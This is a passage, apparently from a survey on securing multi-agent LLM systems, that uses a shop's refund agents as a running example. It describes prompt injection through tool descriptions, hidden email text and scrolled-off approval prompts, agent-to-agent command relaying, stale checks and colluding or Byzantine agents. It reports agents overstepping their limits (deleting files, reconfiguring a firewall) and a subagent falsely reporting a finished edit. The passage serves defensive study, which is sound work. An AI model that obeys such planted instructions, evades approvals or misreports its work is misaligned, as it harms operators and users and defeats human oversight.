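A reviewer also needs information that the compromised agent doesn't control. When Li and colleagues had identical agents debate the same question, attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time on average, since each agent could work out the answer for itself. In customer service, where each agent held different facts, the researchers added a detector that compared messages with the receiver's other evidence. Even when the detector checked every channel, it prevented only 34.0% of attacks, and the system's accuracy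 on legitimate tasks was 90.9%.

Adding an agent to review the records agent's summaries would help the shop little, because the false summary is clear and plausible. A reviewer that opened the order files and the email could notice that the files don't mention any damage, but the planted email might take control of the reviewer too. A reviewer that read only the courier's tracking record would avoid the email, but it could confirm only that the kettle arrived, not whether it worked. For an expensive order, the shop could ask for the kettle back and have someone plug it in before the payments agent sends any money.

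## How do attackers exploit the assumption that inputs and components stay consistent?

A correct check can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. A customer who is owed one refund can exploit this by opening two chat windows and asking for the refund in both. In each chat, the records agent looks up the order and reports that no refund has been made. If both checks happen before either refund is recorded, the payments agent pays twice. Nobody has hijacked an agent, and both reports were true when the records agent made them.

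The double refund is a failure of consistency, whereas in the kettle example the other agents wrongly trust a hijacked records agent's false report of a broken kettle. Even an honest component with genuine credentials can supply something that has since changed or that another component interprets differently.

### Checks that go out of date

Security engineers call the gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that it is allowed to write to a file and then opens the file by name. If an attacker makes the name point to a different file between those two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked.

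Agents leave a longer gap than ordinary programs between checking something and relying on it, because the model needs time to choose each step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, Slack and office work. They judged that 56 offered an opportunity for attack, because an agent would check something that could change before a later step relied on it. This figure does not count successful attacks.

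Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied agents that operate a web browser. The agent sees a page in state s_c and chooses an action a, but by the time it acts the page is in state s_u. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A page can change without causing trouble as long as the agent's action still refers to the same thing. On the Forbes homepage, an advert can load over an article link while the agent is deciding to click the link, so the click opens the advert. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who controls a page can time a change deliberately. For example, the attacker might raise the price of a ticket from $500 to $700 just after an agent with a $600 limit decides to buy it.

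The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Agents that identified a button through the page's code often coped with a changed layout, but no design prevented failures when prices changed or login codes expired. The researchers measured whether the action went wrong but did not estimate how much harm an attacker could do next.

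An agent can reduce this risk by checking the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to the page while the model plans, and cancels the action if it finds any. This cuts the gap between observing the page and acting on it from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't remove the gap, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page for an agent. On a page that changes often, the monitor may also cancel actions that would have been harmless.

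Lilienthal and Hong tried joining two tool calls into one, which cut the average gap in their Slack tests from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic detector missed most vulnerable call sequences, catching 25% of those in the benchmark's model answers and 14% of those the agent planned itself. With all three of their defences, including one that rewrote the user's request, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%, about three tasks in 66. These were early experiments with GPT-4o, and little work has followed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, lists only these two studies under this type of flaw.

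The shop can prevent the double refund more reliably because the payment service keeps the record of refunds. The service can check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single database operation, so the second request fails. A browser agent usually can't do this because the page and the data behind it belong to someone else.

### Approvals that outlast what was approved

A person's approval is also a check, and it may remain in force for months. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* showed what can happen when a tool changes during that time. The researchers connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp tool server and to a second server that they controlled as the attacker. The second server offered a tool that supplied a fact of the day, and the user approved it after seeing a harmless description.

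The second time the server started, it supplied a different tool description, which contained instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. Some agent software showed users the original description but didn't notify them when it changed. The agent didn't have to call the attacker's tool for the attack to work, because the harness put the tool's description into the agent's context. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the agent sent the stolen messages through the genuine WhatsApp server, which was working correctly.

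*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a similar flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When a project included settings for a tool server, Cursor asked the user to approve them once and afterwards checked only their name. Anyone who could edit the shared project could get a harmless command approved, then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command each time the user opened the project, without asking again. The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and on 29 July Cursor released a fix that requires approval after any change to the settings, even an added space.

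Business agents face the same problem. In an illustrative example from Microsoft (2026), an attacker alters the description that the model reads for an invoice-checking tool but leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged. When an analyst then asks about a supplier, the agent also collects the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends them to the tool's server. Microsoft names no victim, but says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026. It advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to system prompts.

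Software can detect such changes by comparing fingerprints. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short value calculated from content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different value. The harness stores the fingerprint of what the user approved, calculates a new one before each use, and asks for approval again if the two differ.

The fingerprint protects only the content it covers. In the fake Postmark package, the malicious line was in the tool's code, so a fingerprint of the tool's description may not have changed. The publisher's background gave little reason for suspicion. Koi found that he used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, published a warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), nine days after the malicious version appeared. An operator can fingerprint a package that runs on its own machines, but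 usually can't inspect code on another company's server.

Even a complete fingerprint of one file may not be enough. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) discusses attacks that leave an approved file alone and alter another file it refers to. The paper proposes extending the approval to the referenced files. This would catch more attacks, but people would have to approve more changes, and someone who sees dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them.

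An approval for a single action can also fail if the action changes before it runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited approval features in software for building agents. Of the eight features where this could be tested, four let the action change after a person had approved it. The paper's own design sends each proposed action to a gateway, a separate program outside the agent's control. The gateway stores the exact tool call, asks for approval and then runs the stored copy, so a later change by the agent has no effect.

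### One input, different views

Running the stored call helps only if the approver saw what was in it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, Cursor asked the user to confirm each outgoing message. The confirmation box appeared to contain only a short greeting, because the stolen chat history was so far to the right that the user had to scroll to see it, and the box had no visible scrollbar. When the user approved the message, the WhatsApp server sent all of it, including the chat history.

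Approval prompts can also mislead users without hiding any text. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* cites reports of coding agents whose prompts showed one file path while a link on the computer redirected the write to another file.

A filter can miss text in much the same way as a person. Before it judges an email, it has to convert the email into a readable form, and it may do this differently from the harness. It might discard the formatting code, stop after a certain length or skip the attachments. The filter's approval therefore gives no assurance about anything that appears only in the version the model receives.

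In the shop, a filter might inspect only the visible text of a customer's email while the harness gives the records agent the full source, including a paragraph in white text on a white background. The filter would correctly classify the visible text as harmless, but the model would still read the hidden paragraph. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email with separate display and plain-text versions, which creates the same mismatch between what an agent reads and what a human reviewer sees.

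The natural remedy is to convert the email into one plain version and give that version to the filter, the reviewer and the model. Anything the conversion removes can't reach the model, but the conversion may also remove something useful, such as a photograph of a broken kettle. A person and a model may also notice different things in the same text. For example, a model processes every line of a 40-page attachment that a busy employee only skims.

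Kodathala and colleagues have the gateway write the approval request from the stored tool call instead of the agent's description. They found that several existing systems let misleading or invisible text reach the approver, so their gateway marks invisible characters and lists every recipient. It puts the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled untrusted.

They tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent blind-copied another address. All 15 models approved the action when they read the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when they read the gateway's version. An honest agent that left the recipient out of a hurried summary would have misled the approvers just as badly.

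With the gateway's version, the models caught 98% of all the attacks in this test, up from 30%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. No people took part, so the results don't show how carefully a person would read the request. In separate trials, an agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests still got an unwanted action approved 45% to 60% of the time.

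### Parts that are harmless on their own

Some attacks combine two pieces of text that are harmless separately but harmful together, even though every component sees the same text and nothing changes. A malicious user who splits a goal into routine requests does something similar, but sends all the pieces to one agent. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put the two pieces in different places.

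In their experiments, a client agent divides each request and sends the parts to specialised remote agents, which other companies might run. The attacker writes the request and has also tampered with the hidden prompt template of one remote agent. The attacker is therefore a malicious user who also has a compromised agent inside the system. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a harmless-looking trigger to one part of an ordinary request, such as a question about reward points in a request that also asks for flights and hotels.
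2. The client agent splits the request, and a router sends each part to a remote agent.
3. If the part with the trigger reaches the tampered agent, the trigger and the hidden template end up in the same prompt, and the agent misbehaves.
4. If that part goes to another agent, nothing happens.

The chance of success is roughly the chance that the trigger reaches the tampered agent, multiplied by the chance that the template then works:

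P(success) ≈ P(route) × P(template)

An attacker can raise the first probability by putting the trigger in a part of the request that the router would normally send to the tampered agent. The researchers simulated the router and varied how much the trigger itself influenced it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two of the models.

| Increase in the chance of reaching the tampered agent | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5-mini |
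|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 22% |
| 40 percentage points | 47% | 51% |
| 80 percentage points | 69% | 73% |

These models misbehaved in at most 5% of runs when only the trigger or only the template was present. For three smaller models, choosing the best positions for the trigger and template and increasing the router's bias raised the average success rate from 23–33% to 60–65%. Arif and colleagues write that false activations in the smaller models stayed near zero, but their results include rates of 40% and 50% when only the template was present.

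The researchers tested PromptGuard and several versions of Llama Guard, which classify text as safe or unsafe. These models detected some of the basic attacks but did much worse after the researchers optimised the attack, and the smallest models detected almost none. Each model classified a single prompt or answer, which might contain nothing suspicious.

Two controls on the system itself also had limited effect. With GPT-5-mini, restricting the remote agents to a list of permitted tools reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 62%. Giving each agent only the part of the request it needed reduced it to 58%. This limited effect makes sense because the tampered agent needed the part containing the trigger.

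These figures probably understate how much a tool list would help. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the tampered agent's output contained a marker word, whether or not the agent did any damage. A tool list could block a real theft and still count as a failure if the agent printed the word. The 73% depends on a strong bias in the simulated router, so it is not an estimate for any real product.

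Arif and colleagues suggest, but did not test, tracking where each piece of text came from, which agents it passed through and what it was combined with. The two pieces of the attack meet in the tampered agent's finished prompt, so that is the obvious place to look, but a company that rents the agent from someone else may not be able to see that prompt. If the courier company replaced its tool server with an agent of its own, the shop would know what it sent to that agent and what came back, but not what the courier added in between.

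### Reports that don't match the facts

Agents often treat a report that something happened as proof that it did. Suppose the payments agent requests a refund and the payment service replies that it has accepted the request. The agent reports that the refund is complete, and the records agent saves a note saying so. If the bank rejects the payment an hour later, the note is wrong, and the front-desk agent may turn the customer away.

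The opposite mistake costs the shop money. The service might make the payment but lose its connection before replying, so the agent records a failure. A dishonest customer can then claim the money never arrived, and the shop's own notes will support the claim.

A TrustFork subagent misled its orchestrator by wrongly reporting that it had finished an edit. Asking such an agent to confirm that it finished adds little, because its second answer may rest on the same mistaken belief.

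The harness's own records can also stop matching what the agent has done. An agent's software often saves its progress so that it can resume after a crash. Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the approval features they audited would repeat an approved action if someone restored an earlier save and resumed from there, because the restored record showed the approval as unused.

A stored note can become false without any memory poisoning. If the shop's notes give a customer's address correctly in March and the customer moves in June, a former flatmate could ask for a replacement kettle and collect it at the old address. A date and a source on each note would help the agent decide when to check it again. The agent has to check with the system that holds the current address, since another agent might repeat the old note.

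*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes checking results instead of relying on the agent's account of them. Before the task, the application lists which objects the agent may change, which changes are allowed and what must not change. The user or a fixed policy approves the list. Afterwards, software compares the approved changes with those it observes. Each approval can be used only once, even if the agent crashes halfway through, so restarting the agent can't repeat the action.

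This prevents a second refund, but a crash at the wrong moment could leave the customer with no refund and the agent with no authority to try again. Someone would then have to find out what happened and issue a new approval. The comparison also covers only the systems the software can read. The software could confirm that the payment service recorded one refund of £180, but without access to the bank's records it couldn't confirm whether the customer had received the money.

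## How do the risks from malicious users and compromised agents differ?

The shop's payment service cannot distinguish a false refund caused by a lying customer from one caused by a hijacked records agent. In both cases, the payments agent uses valid credentials to request a refund of £200 or less. The two attackers differ in how many orders they can affect, whose authority they use and how easily the shop can stop them. The table describes a typical case of each.

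| | Malicious user | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting authority | An ordinary account with a user's normal rights | Whatever rights the agent needs for its job |
| Whose permissions the attacker uses | The user's own, plus any the agent uses for them | The agent's own, plus those of agents that act on its messages |
| Knowledge of the system | What the agent's replies reveal | Potentially the agent's instructions, tools, memory and messages |
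| Who suffers | The operator, other users or outsiders | The operator and anyone whose data or requests the agent handles |
| Reach | One account, unless the agent fails to check ownership | Every task the agent handles and every agent that relies on it |
| Persistence | Until the operator closes the account | From a single task to many months |
| What a log shows | Requests from a particular account, which may look ordinary | The agent apparently doing its normal work |
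| Whom the operator can block afterwards | The account, although its owner may open another | The agent, which also stops its legitimate work and leaves the attacker free |

A compromised agent may do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested software that let agents delete files only within an approved area. No files outside that area were lost, but in 31 of 42 trials an agent with valid permission caused deletions inside it.

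The attacker behind a compromised agent may know less than the table suggests. The agent can read its own instructions and messages, but someone who hijacked it with an email sees none of them unless the agent sends them out. A malicious user gets a reply to each attempt and can use it to adjust the next one.

Logs can also misidentify the source of an action. A login system normally records which account a user's request came from, though not who was using the account. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes dashboards that display whatever name and role an agent reports. A compromised agent can put a trusted agent's name on its output, so an investigator may shut down the trusted agent instead.

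In *SoK*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) place attackers in four positions: outsiders, users, those who control member agents, and those who control shared infrastructure such as a message router or memory store. They warn that position alone doesn't determine what an attacker can do. For example, a records agent that can only read order files is less useful to a thief than one that can also change delivery addresses.

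### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model's response to a harmful command depends on who delivers it. The command told an agent to unpack and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. In July 2025, the researchers delivered it to 18 models in three ways:

- **User:** the attacker typed the command to an agent that could run programs through a terminal.
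- **Document:** a well-meaning user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked up a document with the command hidden in tiny white text.
- **Another agent:** a reading agent found the same kind of document but had no terminal, so it passed the command to a terminal agent.

The command worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) when it came from a user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from a document and all 18 when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did not run the command from the document, and Llama 4 did not run it from the user either, but all three ran it when it came from another agent.

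The researchers kept the agents' structure and the malicious program the same to isolate the effect of the source, but the wording varied. The user and document versions surrounded the command with demands to run it immediately and not to ask for permission, which may have made the models suspicious. The terminal agent received only the command.

The terminal agent was also instructed that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so its job was to obey them. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the requesting agent had higher status. The terminal agent's subordinate role may explain part of the result, whether or not models trust other AIs more than people.

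The headline percentages also leave out many failed attacks, because the researchers tried six versions of the command up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. If each pairing of a model with a version is counted separately, the attack worked in about 74% of pairings when the command came from a user, 58% when it came from a document and 81% when it came from another agent. GPT-4o ran two of the six versions for a user but not for another agent.

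In a further test with three of the models, what the tool allowed mattered at least as much as where the request came from. The order reversed when the researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for checking network connections. Commands from users and documents still got through when placed after a network address, but the request from another agent failed because the receiving agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. The request from another agent worked again when the researchers used a tool whose normal options included running other programs.

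These findings cover models from 2025 or earlier, one type of harmful program, and agents that could run commands. No one seems to have repeated this work exactly on 2026 models, but two later studies compare some of the same channels.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They used models from 2024 and, for each attack, reported the highest success rate among three models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness, including OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. They compared malicious users with outsiders who planted instructions in content, tools or skills.

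| Study | User | Outside content or tools | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues, share of models | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Paul and Nandy, share of attempts | 19% | 43% | 31% |
| Chen and colleagues, share of attempts across eight set-ups | 27–60% | 18–56% | Not tested |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, malicious users succeeded more often than outsiders in seven of the eight set-ups. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework, where malicious users succeeded 47.9% of the time and outsiders 55.7%. The framework also made a large difference. Malicious users succeeded 58.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework, but 38.6% against the same model in OpenClaw.

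Direct injections almost never worked in OpenAI's own tests. The two sets of results seem to conflict, but OpenAI measured attempts to override a developer's rules, while Chen and colleagues also included users who asked for harmful actions and sometimes planted supporting content. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had already worked on another agent, so their rates are a poor guide to how often an untested attack would succeed. The rates are also a poor guide to the effect of the channel alone, because users and outsiders had different goals.

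The three studies rank the channels differently, so they don't show that models generally trust other agents most. They do suggest that protecting one channel may leave another exposed. Paul and Nandy found that signing messages and recording their origins cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8% but left attacks by users at 19%. Checking each agent's input and output text cut attacks by users to 8.4% but left attacks between agents at 31%.

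Chu goes further, claiming that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. In practice, a control at one layer can somewhat reduce attacks at another. When Paul and Nandy added a monitor for unusual traffic between agents, attacks by users also fell, from 19% to 14%.

### What counts as a successful attack

Success rates are also hard to compare when attackers have different goals. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 300 adversarial cases in news, education, finance, healthcare and law, with a team of four agents for each field. The paper tested ten models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

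Six types of attack had 50 cases each. The direct and indirect injections told an agent to call a malicious tool. In impersonation, the user claimed that someone in authority had approved a harmful request. The other three attacks began inside the team:

- **Byzantine agent:** one agent returned false, contradictory or useless output.
- **Contradicting agents:** two agents with similar jobs gave conflicting information.
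- **Colluding agents:** two agents worked together towards a harmful result.

The table shows average success rates across the ten models in AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. The agents worked under a central orchestrator, took fixed turns, or chose which agent would go next.

| Attack | What counted as success | Central orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
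| Direct injection | An agent called the malicious tool | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | An agent called a tool as the attacker wanted | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | An agent called the malicious tool | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | Misleading output or a failed task | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | Harmful output or a failed task | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | A coordinated malicious result | 4% | 13% | 3% |

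Success meant different things for the two kinds of attack, so the results don't show that users are about twice as dangerous as a Byzantine agent. A successful injection made the system do something the attacker had chosen, such as delete a school's quiz records. A Byzantine agent could succeed just by preventing the team from finishing its work. If the shop's records agent returned nonsense all day, that would count as a successful attack even if it caused no false refunds.

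The researchers also measured success differently for the two attacks. They could check whether an injection had succeeded from the record of tool calls, but they used GPT-4o to judge whether a Byzantine agent had caused a failure. On a scale where 100% is perfect agreement with human labels, the evaluation scored 100% for injections and 80% for Byzantine agents.

Collusion looks rare partly because it counted as successful only when both agents achieved their goals. When GPT-4o agents took fixed turns, both colluders did so in 6% of cases, but at least one called its malicious tool in 48%. Even one such call could harm an operator, for example by deleting data.

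Leong shows that the same attacks and responses can produce very different success rates depending on how success is defined. In 14,294 trials, a fake cleanup policy in an agent's memory encouraged it to delete protected files. The average success rate was 1.21% if only deletion calls that named the protected folder counted, 12.9% if calls on a folder containing it also counted, and 20.2% if any deletion call counted. Leong fixed the strictest rule before collecting the data and chose the 12.9% rule afterwards.

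Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a compromised agent that used persuasive language but performed no malicious actions itself. The attack failed in every field, model and team layout. The researchers suggest that current agents may be fairly resistant to attacks that rely on persuasion alone.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gives a counterexample. Six agents running Gemini 3 Flash discussed which tool to use to send a text message. One was an attacker that argued for the wrong tool. The agent at the centre of the group adopted the attacker's answer in the first round, all the others had adopted it by the second round, and they still agreed on it in the tenth.

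This is one illustrative run, so it doesn't show how often persuasion works. But the attacker's task was easier because choosing the wrong messaging tool doesn't sound harmful. The shop's records agent has the same advantage, since it only needs to convince the front-desk agent that a kettle is broken rather than persuade it to steal.

### What each attacker could cost the shop

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the shop allows one refund per order, up to £200, and the records agent handles 500 orders a day. A malicious customer has placed one order, while another attacker has gained control of the records agent. The most each could cost the shop is:

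customer: 1 order × £200 = £200

compromised agent: 500 orders × £200 = £100,000 a day

The loss would reach the £100,000 upper limit only if every order were worth at least £200 and the front-desk agent acted on every false report of damage. If the agent pays only when a customer complains, and 20 customers complain that day, the limit falls to £4,000.

The attacker may not receive much of this money either. If the shop sends refunds only to the original card, the attacker profits only from orders placed by accomplices. The shop still loses the money it refunds to other customers, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to harm the business.

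Different controls change the two figures by different amounts. Each row below adds one control to the original arrangement.

| Control | Customer with one order | Compromised records agent, per day |
|---|---|---|
| No added control | £200 | £100,000 |
| Lower the refund limit to £50 | £50 | £25,000 |
| Allow each customer one refund a month | £200 | £100,000, if every order comes from a different customer |
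| Limit the shop's total refunds to £2,000 a day | £200 | £2,000 |
| Divide the orders among five records agents | £200 | £20,000, if the attacker controls only one |
| Have an employee inspect the returned item before payment | About £0 for a working kettle | About £0 for working items, if the agent can't alter the inspection record |

A monthly limit per customer cuts the maximum gain for someone with ten orders from £2,000 to £200. It does almost nothing against the compromised agent, which can spread false reports across hundreds of innocent customers' orders. The daily limit protects the shop from that agent, but an attacker who uses up the £2,000 limit early in the morning leaves honest customers without refunds for the rest of the day.

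Dividing the work helps only if an attacker can't easily take over all five agents. If they run the same model and read the same inbox, one email might hijack them all, and the exposure returns to £100,000.

Losses also depend on how long the attack goes unnoticed. Ten days of undetected control at the maximum rate would cost £1 million without the daily limit and £20,000 with it. Faster detection helps less against a customer with one order, who may receive the £200 before anyone checks.

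### Attackers who fit both descriptions

Someone who steals a customer's login has a user's authority but isn't the customer the shop agreed to serve. The thief's actions appear in the log under the victim's account, so closing that account punishes the victim. Stronger login checks would help, but they wouldn't stop a customer who lies from their own account.

A memory-poisoning attack such as MINJA involves both risks: a malicious user plants a false record in an agent's shared memory, and the agent is compromised once it relies on that record. Closing the attacker's account does not remove the record, so the operator also has to repair the memory.

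Some systems let outsiders register their own agents. An attacker who does this is a user of the platform and also controls an agent that other components treat as legitimate. Because the agent was malicious from the start, it has no clean version to restore. Lupinacci and colleagues describe a similar threat in which a developer publishes a useful-looking agent with deliberately unsafe instructions, and people install it on their own computers.

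Yang and colleagues point out that the share of hostile agents in an open system can change. Suppose ten agents vote and one is hostile. The attacker loses by nine votes to one, but wins by ten to nine after registering nine more agents. A claim that a system can tolerate a certain share of hostile agents therefore means little without rules about who can join and how many agents each person can register.

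A dishonest person can also make an honest agent spread false information. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports experiments with agents that arranged meetings for students. The models refused direct requests to deceive others, but when a malicious principal presented false information as true, the agent passed it on. Other agents would then receive a false message from an agent that was working properly but whose principal had misled it. The deception test was very small, so it shows only that this can happen.

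An attacker may also alter a message in transit between two honest agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes an intermediary that removes warnings, changes requests or reorders messages without compromising either agent. In the shop, an attacker controlling the message router could change "no damage reported" to "damage confirmed". Replacing the records agent would not help, because it sent the correct report.

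### Is a compromised agent always the greater threat?

A compromised agent can usually cause a larger loss than a single malicious user, but malicious users may cost more in total because there can be so many of them. Suppose one in 100 of the shop's 500 daily orders leads to a false £200 refund. Those five refunds cost the shop £1,000 a day, or £365,000 a year. An attacker who controls the records agent for only one day that year can cost the shop at most £100,000.

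One malicious user can also affect many people if the operator's agent has broad permissions and weak checks, as in the Instagram takeovers. Anyone who learned the method could exploit that flaw, so the attackers didn't need to compromise the assistant for later conversations.

The harm a compromised agent can do depends partly on how readily other agents act on its messages. A subagent with few permissions can still be dangerous if its orchestrator accepts its advice over valid objections, as many orchestrators did in TrustFork. A records agent has much less influence if its summaries go only to an employee who checks the original files.

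However, an operator who makes every agent doubt every message may have a safer system that completes few tasks. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that greater trust made agents disclose more information than they should, but also helped them complete more tasks. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, completed about 5% of tasks at low trust and 71% at high trust.

For the shop, the payments agent deserves the most protection from takeover because it can send money directly. The records agent comes next, as long as the other agents pay refunds based only on what it reports. If the shop starts inspecting returned kettles, a compromised records agent becomes much less dangerous. The more urgent problem may then be a front-desk agent that lets any customer change another customer's delivery address.

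## Can a system stay safe after its model has been fooled?

A fooled model can only request an action, and the software that carries it out can refuse. The shop's payment service would reject a £5,000 refund because it exceeds the £200 limit, even if someone had tricked the payments agent. But this protection depends on a rule that separates harmful actions from legitimate ones, and the £200 limit would not stop a fraudulent refund of £180.

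### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. The shop's records agent has to read order files but has no reason to email strangers, so the shop can run it without an email tool. An attacker who controls the agent can still falsify its reports, but can't use it to email the order files to an outside address.

Before the agent opens any untrusted content, an operator can also have a language model read the user's request and remove the tools that the task doesn't need. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with instructions planted in the tool results. Removing tools cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 14.1% to 3.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7%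 to 73.4%. The surviving attacks presumably used tools that the task needed anyway.

Isolation limits what a component can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox, but attackers can still exploit any channel that has to stay open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Sandboxes also fail when people configure them badly. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw lets users turn sandboxing off, and that faulty settings often let restricted sessions reach sensitive tools on the host computer.

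An agent with excess permissions can cause damage even without an attacker. In one demonstration by Deng and colleagues, a user asked an agent for a security inspection, and it went on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the system. With read-only access, the agent could still have done the inspection, but it could not have changed the firewall or restarted services.

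*INFUSE* (2026) adapted two defences for agents that work through a command line: Progent, which enforces least privilege on tool calls, and CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from the data it reads. Neither measurably reduced attack success when tested with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. This may be because a command line is a single tool that can read, delete or send almost anything, so an agent with permission to use it has few limits left. The paper restricts its conclusion to these adaptations, and other versions may do better.

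### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, one that has tools but never reads untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into CaMeL in 2025. Suppose an employee of the shop asks an agent to summarise today's complaints and send the summary to the manager. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

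1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that fetches the emails, summarises them and sends the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable, and the planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in an email can distort the summary but can't add a step to the program.
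4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its details and their labels, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the result as a simple decision to allow or deny.

The policy in the last step matters because a fixed plan can still use the wrong data. If the program took the manager's address from an email, an attacker could supply a different address without changing the plan. A policy could block the program from sending customers' details to any address that came from an email.

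*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the fixed plan with no policies switched on. The study split AgentDojo's tasks between an orchestrator and specialised subagents, gave every agent its own CaMeL, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and for Claude Fable 5 from 1.5% to zero. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test, so its low rates may partly reflect refusals.

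CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If it then found an unexpected problem, it couldn't add a step as an ordinary agent can, because a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

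The few attacks that still worked all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email their details to an outsider. CaMeL kept the instruction away from the planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator, but the orchestrator included a summary containing the instruction in its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model added the email to the plan. The system leaked the data even though every agent followed CaMeL's rules.

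Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each message between agents two parts. One contains instructions, which can't depend on any tool result, and the other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. An interpreter enforces the separation. No attack succeeded against this design, but it lowered the task completion rate on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The guarantee covers systems in which each subagent has a single parent, so it doesn't extend to peers that message each other freely.

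A flaw in the current interpreter may also let a value keep its trusted label when untrusted data determined it. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if an email mentions a problem. If the email doesn't mention one, "approved" stays at yes and may still be labeled trusted, even though its value depended on the email.

Even with a perfect interpreter, untrusted data would still affect which of the program's existing steps run. If the shop's program requests a refund whenever an email reports damage, a false report leads to a refund without changing the program.

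### FIDES: tracking what the model has read

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the model keep planning as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

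readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the manager and the accountant may read an order file, and the accountant and the courier may read an invoice, only the accountant may read a summary of both. FIDES applies the labels in four steps:

1. A tool returns some data with its labels.
2. If the data is less trusted than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
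3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it.
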